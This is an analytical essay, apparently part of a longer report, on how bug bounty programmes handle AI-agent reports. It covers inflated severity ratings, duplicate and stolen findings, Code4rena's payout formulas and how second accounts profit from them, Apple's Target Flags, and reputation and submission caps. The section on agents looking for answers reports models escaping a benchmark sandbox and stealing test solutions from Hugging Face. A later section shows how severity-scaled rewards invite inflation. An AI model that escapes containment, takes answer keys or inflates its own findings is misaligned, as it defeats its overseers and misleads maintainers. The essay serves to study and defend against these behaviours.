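A good test came in November 2026. At curl's request, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that looks for flaws in important open-source software, examined the project. On 5 November curl received an email announcing 45 security vulnerabilities, with a report and a reproducer for each, and 23 ordinary bugs. The scanner rated one of the vulnerabilities Medium and the other 44 Low. The maintainers' initial verdicts appear in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026):

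| curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all rated Low | 5 | 11.1% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 6.7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2.2% |

The last finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 reports identified something that needed fixing. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Earlier in the year, about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports had turned out to be ordinary bugs.

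An earlier scan with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic initially gave only to selected partners, had produced five claims about curl. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Between the two scans, the share of findings with no real bug behind them fell from three in five to four in 45, while the share that were ordinary bugs rose from one in five to four in five. Five findings are too few to show a trend, and Anthropic may have used a different model for the second scan, but the change is in the predicted direction. Stenberg's wider experience also fits the prediction. He wrote in the October post that invented flaws had practically vanished, but that AI models, like people, were still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at judging severity.

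The 80% figure needs some caution. curl had recently raised its standard for a Low vulnerability and was rejecting more far-fetched cases. At the earlier rate of 43%, about 19 of the 45 findings would have been ordinary bugs, rather than 36. The stricter standard would explain the whole difference only if it accounted for the other 17, and Stenberg doesn't say how many findings it affected. The scanner's severity ratings were also fairly modest, since nearly all were at the lowest level available for a vulnerability. curl had not yet analysed the 23 findings that the scanner called ordinary bugs. Any vulnerability among those would be a case of understated severity, so the results so far mainly test for overstatement.

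### Ratings in Anthropic's other findings

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic and about 50 partners search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos rated High or Critical. Of these, 1,587 were real, and 1,094 kept a High or Critical rating. The model had overrated the other 493 real findings, and 165 findings were false, so overrating accounted for three-quarters of the errors.

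This sample can't show understatement either, because it includes only findings that the model had rated highly. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* covers a smaller but more useful set of 27 published flaws that Mythos had rated Medium or above. Maintainers and independent assessors later scored 14 of them differently. Mythos had overstated the severity of 13 and understated one. Seven of the 13 had been rated Critical, and a Critical rating can only be wrong by being too high. Among the flaws rated below Critical, Mythos overstated six and understated one, which is still lopsided but much weaker evidence of a tendency to overstate.

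Maintainers seem stricter about severity than hired reviewers. Garrity calculates that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% High or Critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that high. By contrast, WaveSpeedAI, citing Anthropic, reports that expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports and came within one level in 98%. The contractors may have reviewed an easier selection, or judged flaws by their general type while maintainers knew how people used the software. If so, an operator who tunes an agent to satisfy contractors could still send maintainers inflated reports.

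Anthropic's validity rate has meanwhile gone up. Anthropic (2026) reports that reviewers had confirmed 90.8% of 1,900 findings by 22 May 2026 and 94.2% of 6,376 by 2 November. Both rates are far higher than curl's 11.1%, but maintainers may still consider a real finding an ordinary bug.

### Overclaiming without a bounty

curl no longer pays for reports, and nobody offered the scanner money for a higher rating. Anthropic does publicise how many serious flaws its models find, so a company in its position has some interest in a high count, but nothing suggests that it asked the scanner to exaggerate. Greed is therefore a poor explanation for these results.

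Feng and colleagues asked eight language models to score 240 Huntr reports written by other people, so a high score would not have benefited the models. Even with the best prompting, the models placed only half the reports at the right severity level. Every combination of model and prompt overrated at least 45% of the reports, and the worst overrated 91%. The bias toward overrating wasn't quite universal, since one combination underrated 48%. But when the prompt included an example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low-severity reports.

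Their explanation is that a high score needs only one plausible route to disaster, whereas a low score requires ruling such routes out. The models also treated possible harm as if it had happened. In one report, an attacker could overwrite files, and the reporter suggested that the attacker might use this to install a login key. The flaw disclosed no data, so the correct rating for how much the attacker could read was None, but every model that gave a usable rating answered High.

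Most of the models in the main study are old, but the newer Claude Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake on the email-address flaw. It assumed an account takeover and gave a score of 6.1. After another model rewrote the report to separate the reporter's claims from the observed effects, the score fell to 4.2.

The agents' errors were in the predicted direction, toward inflated severity, but the economic explanation is untested because none of these studies compared the same agent with and without a reward for higher severity. Agents apparently exaggerate even without such a reward, and adding one might make the exaggeration worse.

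Google saw the same kind of error where money was available. In March 2026, seven months before it stopped accepting most reports to its open-source programme, Google complained of a surge in AI-generated submissions. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*, writes that some contained invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw, while others described real coding mistakes that an attacker couldn't reach or that hardly mattered. Google didn't say how many there were of each, so its complaint can't show which problem lasts longer.

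### Who decides the severity

A programme's simplest defence is to set the severity rating itself. curl used to set ratings with the reporter, as Stenberg (2025) explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Under curl's current policy, the security team chooses one of four levels. It refuses to use CVSS, which it calls "a broken system", and considers factors such as the build configuration and how widely people use the affected options.

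This removes the direct gain from an inflated claim, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Reviewers still have to read the claim and may have to defend their verdict. An agent can keep arguing at little cost long after a person would have given up, so a limit on appeals matters more than it used to. Apple allows three weeks to request a reassessment of a reward. It also ignores information that arrives after it has fixed the problem, except for longer exploit chains.

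A written threat model helps agents avoid overrating flaws that an attacker can exploit only with privileged credentials. Mythos rated a flaw in Temporal Server, which coordinates automated tasks, as Critical. According to Help Net Security, the maintainers scored it 2.3 because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. For the storage system MinIO, an outside firm lowered another Critical rating to High, and MinIO then lowered it to Medium. That attack required an existing administrator-level key and gave only read access. An agent can't easily learn from source code who is supposed to hold such keys, but a project can state this in its threat model.

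Agents may follow such a document more consistently than people do, because the operator can apply it to every finding before submission. Anthropic has given its partners a tool for building threat models, and Garrity suspects that generic instructions explain some of Claude's inflated ratings. But a written rule isn't always enough. In the main study by Feng and colleagues, every model got the Scope question wrong for an example from the CVSS specification. A project that relies on a threat model should enforce it in the test, as RECEIPT does by giving the attacker and the victim separate accounts.

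### Apple's Target Flags

Apple goes further and ties the reward to the access a proof actually obtains. Its Target Flags, announced in October 2025, work like the flags in a hacking competition. Each time a device starts, the system picks random numbers and stores them in memory that every program can read. The reporter's attack must then make the vulnerable program do something with those numbers.

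An attack must crash the program with the chosen number in a register, a small storage location in the processor, to prove control of that register. It must make the program use a chosen address to prove that it can read or write any part of memory, and make the program jump to that address to prove that it can run code. The kernel has its own set of numbers, so a flaw in an ordinary program can't pass for one in the kernel. The level of control proven determines the reward, and Apple pays only part of the reward for a proof that controls between 32 and 64 bits of a register.

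The numbers aren't secret, so the evidence is which program used them. Apple's own sample code reads the target address and then deliberately crashes itself there, which produces a crash log with the right number but involves no vulnerability. Apple therefore has to confirm that the program in the log is the one under attack. A second flag, for the database that records which apps may use private data, has a similar weakness. A user who grants a terminal full disk access can change that database without any exploit. Apple's longer sample script checks that an important system protection is still on, but that check wouldn't detect the extra permission, whereas a replay on a standard device would.

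With those checks, Target Flags are probably the strongest defence against inflation by agents, because a frightening description doesn't help an agent capture a higher flag. Capturing one is also easier for a capable agent than for most people. Help Net Security describes a test in which Mythos turned known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits in 181 of 250 attempts, although the researchers had removed the browser's other protections. An honest person who finds a serious flaw but can't build the exploit may lose most of the reward.

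The flags measure access, though, and many flaws do harm in other ways. Apple doesn't offer flags for every category. Where there are none, it asks for a written analysis, which a reviewer has to judge. A flag also wouldn't have settled the dispute over curl's endless loop.

### Raising the bar and working in public

Another response is to stop treating the smallest flaws as vulnerabilities. Google dropped rewards for some lower tiers in March 2026, and curl has raised its standard for a Low rating. Both changes work on reports from agents because they don't depend on the reporter's motives. But a minimum severity also gives reporters a new reason to exaggerate bugs that fall just below it, so programs also need an independent severity rating.

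Low-severity bugs can still be dangerous. Epoch AI notes that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both saw Mythos combine them into high-severity attacks. The curl project also can't ignore every Low report. Stenberg explains that if curl refuses to give a real vulnerability an official number, the reporter can appeal and another organisation may assign one. If curl calls a finding an ordinary bug, it doesn't have to write a security advisory, but it still has to fix the bug. Eleven of the bugs from Anthropic's scan were still unfixed on 18 November.

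curl's latest change is to handle minor reports in public. It was receiving about ten reports a day when it made the decision, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. Since 26 October, anyone who believes a flaw is Low or Medium has had to post it on the project's public issue tracker. High and Critical reports stay private on HackerOne. If a reporter sends a minor flaw there, curl closes the report as informative, publishes it and asks for a new one on the public tracker.

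Maintainers of curl first label a public report for assessment, then mark it as Low, Medium or no vulnerability. Anyone can comment, and Stenberg (2026) promises in *Scrutinize our assessments* to reconsider a rating if someone offers a reasonable and convincing objection. He hopes outsiders will share the work and improve the fixes. But attackers may learn of a flaw weeks before users get a corrected release, so curl limits the policy to less serious problems.

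Handling reports publicly may embarrass people who habitually exaggerate. An agent has no reputation to protect, although its operator might. Anthropic's 45 findings are now on the tracker with curl's verdicts beside them, where potential users of the scanner can see them. The offer to reconsider is riskier, because language models can produce reasonable-sounding objections with little effort. The policy was only ten days old when the scan's findings arrived, so it is too early to say whether it reduces exaggeration or only makes the disputes public.

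### Training on severity

To get an agent to find important flaws, a developer might scale its training reward by severity. If the reward depends on the agent's own rating, training will teach it to call everything Critical. Having a second model assign the rating may not help much, because such models tend to rate possible harm as if it had been demonstrated. On the email-address flaw, a story about account takeover could raise the score from 3.5 to 8.1 even if the agent had found nothing new about the software. Ratings based on captured flags would be much harder to inflate, but they would also train the agent to build working attacks.

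A developer could instead reward the final severity and deduct points for the gap between the agent's rating and the final one. If the deduction grows with the square of the gap and the grader ignores the agent's rating, the agent does best by giving its honest average estimate. In practice the agent's rating may influence the grader. Suppose the final score moves a fraction a of the way from the true severity towards the agent's claim. If each point of final severity earns r and the squared gap costs λ, the most profitable exaggeration is

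a × r / (2 × λ × (1 − a)²)

With a at 0.2, r at 1 and λ at 0.1, we would expect the agent to overstate severity by about 1.6 points, which is often enough to turn a Medium flaw into a High one. Raising λ to 1 cuts this to about 0.16 points. Hiding the agent's own rating from the grader would keep the rating from influencing the grader, but the grader would still have to read the agent's description of the harm.

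## Duplicate, stolen and looked-up findings

A report can describe a real flaw, prove it and rate its severity fairly, and still not deserve a bounty because someone else found the flaw first. Programmes pay for information they don't already have, so the first valid report of a flaw usually earns the whole bounty and later ones earn nothing.

Under this rule, a reporter gains nothing by sending the same flaw to a programme twice, or by passing it to a friend who sends it too. But it also makes the value of a finding depend on work the reporter can't see. Someone who has spent two weeks on a flaw may learn that another researcher reported it the day before, or that the company's engineers already knew.

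Honest researchers often submit duplicates. In Bugcrowd's early public programmes, roughly 40% of submissions were duplicates. In its invitation-only programmes, where researchers had better records, the share was at most 38%, so skill seems to have helped very little. These figures are more than ten years old, but the causes remain. Researchers work from the same published scope, often with the same scanners, and an easy flaw keeps attracting reports until the programme fixes it.

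People also exploit duplication. A reporter who finds one missing permission check that affects five pages can send five reports and hope for five bounties. In contests that divide a prize among everyone who found a flaw, a second account lets one person collect two shares. A flaw that one organisation has publicly fixed may still exist in another's copy of the same software, and a reporter can present it there as a discovery. Such reports can be useful because the second organisation needs to know about the flaw, but the reporter has done little of the work that bounties pay for.

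### The HackerOne insider

The best-documented theft of findings was by an employee of HackerOne, a bounty platform, who had access to its database of vulnerability reports from 4 April to 23 June 2022. The employee triaged reports for numerous customers, according to TechTarget's *HackerOne incident raises concerns for insider threats*, so reading other people's unpublished findings was part of the job. HackerOne says the employee anonymously resubmitted some of those findings to the same customers from outside the platform to claim extra bounties.

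HackerOne found out on 22 June, when a customer complained about a message from someone called "rzlr" that used intimidating language and resembled a report the customer already had. HackerOne replied that researchers commonly find the same flaw independently, but the customer was sceptical and gave detailed reasons. According to the timeline in The Stack (2022), HackerOne identified a likely culprit within 11 hours. Within 24 hours it had cut off the employee's access and remotely locked their laptop. It interviewed the employee on 24 June, collected the laptop on 27 June, and by 29 June had warned seven customers whom it knew or suspected the employee had contacted. It fired the employee on 30 June and published its report the next day.

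Security Affairs' *Unfaithful HackerOne employee steals bug reports to claim additional bounties* (2022) describes how HackerOne used access logs to identify the employee. Only one employee had opened every report that customers thought someone had reused. HackerOne also found a second account that had received bounties for a handful of reports. Payment companies helped HackerOne trace that money to an account that benefited the employee, and network traffic provided more evidence linking the employee's two accounts.

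Reports differ on how many customers paid. Cimpanu (2022) writes in *HackerOne discloses malicious insider incident, and nobody's surprised* that seven companies did, but the passages that other outlets quote from HackerOne mention seven customers contacted and only a handful of bounties. HackerOne classed all the employee's submissions as duplicates and found none that had affected the original researcher's bounty. The customers who paid twice therefore seem to have borne the loss. A Twitter account in the name of rzlr accused HackerOne of making "baseless claims".

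The first-reporter rule did stop one attempt. On 9 May rzlr approached Sage, a business software company, about a vulnerability. Sage insisted on a report through HackerOne, found that another researcher had already reported the flaw, and paid nothing. It isn't clear whether rzlr had taken this finding from the database, but the episode suggests why a thief would rather write to customers directly. A programme can recognise a duplicate only if someone compares the two reports.

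The case also revived an old complaint. Cimpanu recalls that in 2019 a Romanian researcher accused HackerOne staff of reusing his findings, and others then made similar accusations. They said a moderator would close their report as informative, and when they sent the same bug to other programmes, those programmes would reject it as a duplicate. Nobody published any proof, and the 2022 case doesn't provide it, because that employee resubmitted flaws to customers who had already received reports of them, not to other companies.

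One innocent explanation for the older stories is that a flaw shared by several companies will attract several reporters. A reporter whose finding is rejected as a duplicate usually can't check, because the earlier report is private. This secrecy would also let a programme avoid paying for a real finding by falsely calling it a duplicate. Such a programme would be hard to spot when honest ones reject 40% of submissions as duplicates.

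### What duplication predicts about agents

Agents built on the same models should find the same flaws at about the same time, even without any fraud. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and two researchers each find 10 of them at random. On average, they will have one flaw in common. If both instead run the same model, which is good at spotting 20 of the 100 flaws and finds a random 10 of those 20 on each run, they will have five in common on average. The share of duplicates in the second researcher's reports rises from 10% to 50%.

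This prediction fails if the share of duplicates stays level as reporters adopt the same models, or if the duplicates mostly concern flaws that have been in a programme's queue for years. Fraud is a competing explanation. If people send duplicates mainly to collect extra bounties, duplicates should be rare in projects that pay nothing.

The HackerOne case suggests that an agent rewarded for producing a correct answer will look for that answer when it is available, instead of working it out. The employee had a motive, as many bounty hunters do, but also had access to the answers. This broadens the earlier prediction that agents will submit known flaws as discoveries. The broader prediction is wrong if agents with access to the answers seldom use them.

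### Same tools, same findings

curl is a good place to test the prediction about shared models, because it no longer pays for reports and nearly all its reporters use AI. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, put the volume in May at more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025. He had already noticed in April that these reports "easily get very detailed duplicates" in a way that human writing could not produce, in a post that the link-sharing service Flus (2026) reproduces in part. By October his explanation was the predicted one. Stenberg attributed the duplicates to more than one person running the same tools.

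Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had the same problem. In May 2026 its lead developer, Linus Torvalds, called the private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* reports that he blamed researchers who ran the same AI tools on the same code. People on the list spent their time telling reporters that developers had fixed a bug a week or a month earlier. The Swedish electronics magazine etn.se's *New problem* reports that the same flaw can arrive several days running. Shared models would produce that timing, which is harder to explain if people were finding old flaws independently by chance.

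Neither project gives a rate for duplicates, however. Stenberg's October slides chart the rates of slop, ordinary bugs and confirmed vulnerabilities, but not of duplicates. The only measured rate for an agent is XBOW's, and its share of duplicates in 2025 was well below the earlier share for people on Bugcrowd. XBOW had few rivals with comparable agents at the time, so its result is weak evidence about what happens when hundreds of people run the same model. It does count against the simpler idea that agents produce duplicates because they can find only obvious flaws.

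curl also ran something close to an experiment when its maintainers refused vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026. If many people were running similar tools during that month, they should have accumulated the same findings and sent them all when curl reopened. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, expected a significantly higher risk of duplicates for this reason. The first report came 30 minutes after curl reopened on 3 August, but there was no flood. Stenberg's weekly email of 8 August 2026 counts seven reports in the first week, one of them a confirmed new vulnerability of low severity. That is no more than a normal week in May.

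This counts slightly against the prediction, or at least against the idea that operators scan continuously and save what they find. They may instead run their tools when they intend to report something, in which case they went to other projects while the inbox was closed. Stenberg, who is on other projects' security teams, saw no real slowdown there in July.

Published fixes can also lead agents to duplicate each other's findings. When curl announces a new set of vulnerabilities, Stenberg writes, "an army of AI-using researchers" gives the fixes to their models and looks for similar mistakes or for gaps in the repairs. This work is legitimate, and some of it helps curl. But everyone starts from the same fixes on the same day, so many will presumably reach the same result. Stenberg also thinks that if curl had not asked Anthropic to scan its code in November, others with capable tools would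 probably have found and reported the same flaws.

The evidence supports the prediction's direction, and at curl it rules out bounty money as the motive, but the size of the effect is unknown. A platform could measure it fairly easily by comparing how often two reports of the same flaw arrive within about a week of each other today with how often they did in 2022.

### Agents that looked for the answers

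In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, on ExploitGym, which Willison (2026) describes as a benchmark of turning reported vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took test solutions from its database. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before anyone had traced the intrusion to OpenAI, confirms unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets.

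The prediction was that agents would take answers within reach, as the HackerOne employee did. The models did look for answers, but they went further than predicted. OpenAI had given them no direct internet access, and the answers belonged to another company. A human bounty hunter who broke into a second company to prove a flaw in the first would risk prison for one bounty, which is probably why the human record has no good parallel.

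One incident can't show how often agents do this, and the conditions were unusual. OpenAI had reduced the models' normal refusals for the test, and the evaluation prompted them to pursue advanced attacks. Models already trying to break into one system may readily break into another.

By contrast, the agents in the AnyPoC experiment had internet access but apparently didn't look up existing proofs. They often submitted invalid ones instead, which probably took less effort than searching. Agents may look for existing proofs mainly when they can't pass more easily by inventing one. If so, a verifier that catches invented proofs could make looking them up more common. Neither case tests whether agents would stop looking up proofs if the verifier also checked that a finding was new.

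### When finders share the reward

Some programmes pay later reporters as well as the first. Code4rena runs contests in which many people inspect the same blockchain software and share a fixed prize pool. Each flaw is worth a number of points, everyone who reports it gets some of them, and the pool is divided in proportion to points. This removes the race to report first, so an agent that takes an extra hour to check a finding doesn't lose the whole reward to one that reported it without checking.

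But sharing invites people to enter twice. Copies from a single account don't help, because Code4rena's *Judging criteria* treat them as one report, so the trick requires a second account. To discourage it, Code4rena made each flaw worth less in total as more reports of it came in. Under its earlier formula, when n people reported a flaw, each received this fraction of its points:

0.9^(n−1) / n

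Dividing by n splits the points equally, and multiplying by 0.9^(n−1) reduces the total by another tenth for each report after the first. In Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution*, a high-severity flaw worth 10 points earns two finders 4.5 points each, or three finders 2.7 each. CodeHawks' *Payouts* has the same formula with different points for each severity.

Suppose there are n reports of a flaw, one of which is yours, and you add a copy from a second account. There are now n + 1 reports, and two are yours, so you receive

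2 × 0.9^n / (n + 1)

Dividing this by what you would have received honestly gives

1.8n / (n + 1)

If you are the only finder, sending a second copy of your report leaves you with 0.9 times your honest points. If one other person has found the flaw, the second copy gets you 1.2 times as much, raising your score from 4.5 points to 5.4, while the other finder drops from 4.5 to 2.7. A security researcher who writes as Drastic Watermelon (2025) noticed this and calculated the gain from larger numbers of copies in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*. With two other finders, sending three reports instead of one raises your score from 2.7 to 3.9.

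Code4rena has since changed the factor. Its *Awarding* gives 0.85, which makes the multiplier 1.7n/(n + 1). Under Nethermind's *Reward Distribution*, a set of rules for paying AI agents, a high-severity finding starts with a weight of 16 and loses 1 for each duplicate until it reaches 4, regardless of which agent was first. The table shows how one extra copy changes the copier's points under the three rules, assuming that Nethermind divides a finding's reward equally and that the copier can enter a second agent.

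| Reports before copying, including the copier's | 0.9 formula | Code4rena now (0.85) | Nethermind, high severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.13 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.42 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 1.55 | 1.56 |

All three rules punish copying only when nobody else has found the flaw. Code4rena's change reduces the gain from copying but doesn't remove it. The factor would have to fall to 0.5 to make a single copy unprofitable no matter how many others had found the flaw. But at 0.5, five honest finders would each get about 1% of a lone finder's points, compared with 13% under the 0.9 formula.

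Code4rena's other bonuses do more to discourage copying. Code4rena adds 30% to the points of the report it selects for publication. If one other person has reported the flaw and the copier's original would have been selected anyway, the copy reduces this bonus along with the other points, and the copier gains only 0.3%. A separate prize for the person with the most unique findings also discourages copying, because each copy makes a finding less unique.

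The penalty also reduces the payout by less than it reduces the points, because copying lowers the total number of points in the contest and makes each remaining point worth a slightly larger share of the pool. In the extreme case, someone with the only valid finding receives the whole pool whether or not they copy it, so the 10% penalty doesn't reduce their payout.

### When many agents agree

The formulas rely on a copier not knowing whether anyone else has the flaw. Drastic Watermelon considers this uncertainty the copier's biggest difficulty. If there is at most one possible rival, copying pays on average only when the chance that the rival has the flaw is above 53% under the 0.9 formula, or above 73% under Code4rena's current formula.

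Shared models make that chance much easier to estimate. An operator can run an agent ten times on the same code and see which flaws turn up every time. Rivals using the same model will probably report those flaws too, so they are worth submitting more than once, while flaws that turn up in only one run are better submitted once. Some contests reveal the same information by judging reports before the deadline, so a reporter learns of a duplicate while there is still time to submit another copy.

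Honest operators also earn less when many agents report the same flaw. In one of Code4rena's worked examples, the only finder of a high-severity flaw receives $4,799, while a flaw with 19 reports pays $17 to a finder with full credit and no bonus. This could be sensible, because an organisation that can run the same model itself has little reason to pay outsiders much for its results, and the money goes instead to whoever finds what the model misses. But the low payout doesn't reflect how dangerous the flaw is, because an attacker's agent can also find a flaw that is easy enough for 19 agents to find.

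Paying only the first reporter avoids the copying problem, but this rule also works worse when agents run on the same models. If twenty agents can find a flaw on the day the code appears, the bounty goes to the operator who scans earliest and does the least checking before reporting. The sharing rule is therefore probably better for honest agents, if the platform can tell when two reports come from the same operator.

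### Detecting copies and keeping answers out of reach

Catching someone who copies a report is harder than it used to be. Drastic Watermelon suggests that judges can look for similar wording, and that an AI-text detector would expose anyone who used a language model to disguise the copying. Both ideas assume that honest people write differently from one another. Two honest operators of the same model may now send nearly identical reports, so similarity is weak evidence of fraud. Checks on identity and tax details still work because an operator needs somewhere to receive the money. HackerOne also used the payment trail to confirm its suspicions.

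Grouping reports by root cause works equally well for people and agents. Code4rena treats all reports of the same underlying vulnerability as duplicates, even if they describe different attacks or levels of harm, and lets judges give 25%, 50% or 75% credit to a report that misses the worst consequence. This removes the profit from splitting one mistake into five reports. Deciding what counts as one cause is difficult. A programme that already replays proofs of concept could fix the first flaw and replay the later proofs on the repaired copy. If a proof still works, there is a separate flaw or a gap in the fix, and either deserves another review. If it fails, the cause was probably the same, though a broad fix can block an unrelated attack by accident.

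Timestamps show which report arrived first, but not whether the reporter did the work. They are most useful against people who read a published fix and report the flaw as their own. Ethereum's competition for its Fusaka upgrade counts a duplicate only if it arrives before the fix becomes public, and forum posts and chat messages count as public. Organisers can apply this rule without judging whether an agent looked anything up. Timestamps could also address some of the hunters' complaints. A programme could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each report when it arrives, which reveals nothing about the contents. If it later rejected a report as a duplicate, it could show the reporter the earlier report once the flaw was fixed, and the reporter could check that text against the published fingerprint.

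Torvalds favours openness for a different reason, which is that reporters on a private list can't see one another's reports and so keep sending duplicates. The kernel's rules now require people to report AI-found bugs in public, and curl made a similar change for minor flaws in October. Public reports should reduce honest duplication, as long as agents search the tracker before submitting. They also let anyone copy a finding, but a copy submitted to the same project arrives too late to earn a reward.

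HackerOne caught the employee through access logs, which showed that no other employee had opened all the stolen reports. It afterwards promised better logging, more isolation of customer data, and models that flag unusual access before a customer complains, according to Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor* (2022). Looking for unusual access works for people, but a triage agent that opens every report as part of its job would never stand out, so a platform would need to control where the agent can send information as well as what it reads. Logs also don't record what a model learned in training, so an agent may reproduce a published flaw from memory, and its operator may not know.

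The safest course for benchmarks is to keep the answers off any system the agent could reach and use flaws that nobody has published. Since the ExploitGym incident, benchmark developers can no longer assume that blocking internet access, as RECEIPT's test on known flaws did, is enough on its own for the strongest models. They could also check whether new findings suspiciously resemble the answer key. For example, an exploit might repeat an arbitrary variable name from the official solution.

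A bounty programme can't hide past fixes from agents, and wouldn't want to, because old fixes help them find related flaws. But it can stop rewarding findings that any agent would make. Code4rena's *Historical info* describes a one-hour "bot race" that once opened each contest. Code4rena paid for the best automated report, shared the results with everyone within 24 hours of the start, and ruled those flaws out of scope for the rest of the contest. It has since discontinued the race, but the idea suits a time when many reporters run the same models. A programme could scan its own code with the popular models, fix or list what they found, and pay outsiders only for flaws the scan missed. At RECEIPT's budget of $20 per application, the scan would cost less than one small bounty. Reviewing the results would cost far more, as curl discovered with its 45 findings, but the programme would review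 each flaw only once.

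## Reputation scores, submission limits, fees and ending payment

Even a programme that has fixed or listed everything the popular models can find will receive more reports than its reviewers have time to read. Bounty platforms had this problem long before AI agents and dealt with it by restricting who could submit and how often. Some now make reporters put money at risk, and a few programmes have stopped paying altogether. These measures are meant to change what the sender does, so their effect depends on who or what the sender is.

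### How HackerOne's Signal score works

HackerOne's reputation points accumulate, so a prolific reporter can build a high total while sending plenty of invalid reports. Signal is the average number of points per report. According to HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation*, it runs from −10, for someone who sends only spam, to 7, for someone whose reports are all valid. The average excludes duplicates and withdrawn reports, and reporters have no Signal until programmes have closed more than three of their reports.

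Under HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, a programme can require a minimum Signal of anywhere from −1.0 to 7.0. The default for most programmes is 0, and only the past 365 days count. The share of a reporter's reports that must be valid to reach the minimum depends on how programmes close the wrong ones. The table gives this share, assuming that all wrong reports get the same verdict and that informative reports count as zeros in the average.

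| Minimum Signal | Wrong reports marked informative (0 points) | Marked not applicable (−5) | Marked spam (−10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any share | 42% | 59% |
| 1.0 | 14% | 50% | 65% |
| 3.0 | 43% | 67% | 76% |

A programme that marks wrong reports informative to be kind therefore greatly weakens the minimum Signal rule. XBOW's agent benefited because programmes marked most of its failed reports informative. Its decided reports, excluding duplicates, give a Signal of about 4.2, even though only 64% of them were valid. HackerOne describes a minimum above 3.0 as very restrictive and says that a minority of active researchers reach it.

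Reporters whose Signal is below a programme's minimum can still send three trial reports, shared across all the programmes whose minimum they don't meet. One valid report restores the full three. Anyone who uses all three without success must wait 90 days. Suppose an operator sends unchecked candidates, of which 20% are real, and waits for each verdict before sending the next. If its Signal stayed below the minimum, it would send about five reports on average before its first 90-day pause.

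### Did the limits cut invalid reports?

Laszka and colleagues, citing HackerOne, report that invalid submissions fell from 54% of the total before the platform began to act to around 25% afterwards. They credit the fall to Signal Requirements and the Rate Limiter, which caps how many reports someone can send. HackerOne is the only source for these figures, and it divides the credit differently in its own posts.

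HackerOne launched reputation scores first and basic rate limits three months later. The shares of useful reports in its *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs* imply that 53% of reports were invalid at the start, 39% after reputation scores and 36% after rate limits. *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*, the HackerOne post that announced the Signal minimum, says earlier measures had cut noise by about half, to 28%. If that is right, most of the fall happened before any programme could set a minimum Signal.

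The earlier measures may not have caused all of the fall in the share of invalid reports either, because HackerOne had no comparison group. In 2015, about 47% of reports to its public programmes were invalid, against 15% in invitation-only ones. Moving a third of all reports from public to invitation-only programmes would have lowered the platform's overall invalid share by about 11 percentage points, even if nobody had become more careful.

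HackerOne had good reason to target individuals, since 10% of hackers produced half the noise. But it didn't say how many valid reports its limits kept out, and Laszka and colleagues expected strict rules to reduce valid reports too. This could happen at Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, whose security team began requiring a Signal of 1.0 in early 2026. Newcomers could still report at first, but on 19 February the team closed its HackerOne programme to researchers without a Signal, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). A newcomer who finds a real flaw now has to find the right person on the project's Slack chat to report it.

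### Caps on open reports

Other platforms limit how many reports someone can have waiting for review. Intigriti's *Submission limits (open submissions)* allows a reporter two open reports if fewer than 20% of their last 20 were valid, seven if 60% to 80% were, and an unlimited number above 80%. Bugcrowd's *Submission Limit* allows new accounts one report awaiting review at a time and six submissions a week. An established account gets the same weekly limit if its accuracy over 90 days falls below 50%.

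Apple introduced a cap on security bug reports in June 2026, along with a 30-day cool-off period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. The cap became public in August because it had blocked Bynario, a seven-person security start-up with a serious bug to report. Bynario had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks, including an exploit that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. The company had sent Apple eight reports in 2025 and five in 2026 before it hit the limit, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). Apple contacted Bynario after the Financial Times asked about the case, and says that researchers can easily request a higher limit.

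A cap on open reports restricts honest reporters when reviews are slow. Apple says it resolves most reports within 90 days. If Bynario could have only five reports open at once and each took the full 90 days, reporting 50 bugs would take about two and a half years.

Submission caps can encourage operators to check their findings before reporting them. An operator with 50 possible vulnerabilities and five submissions has a reason to find out which are real, because each false report uses a submission that a real one could have used. A beginner whose findings are all false doesn't have this reason, because they have no real reports to displace.

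Apple's rules for people it has already penalised are better, because strong evidence can make up for a bad record. Someone who repeatedly sends ineligible reports may face a 180-day pause, and more than two pauses can lead to permanent removal. But Apple still processes a paused reporter's work if their report captures a Target Flag or comes with a complete virtual copy of the operating system that demonstrates the problem. The same exception would make sense for the cap, since it would let an exploit like Bynario's through without a special request.

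### Entry fees and deposits

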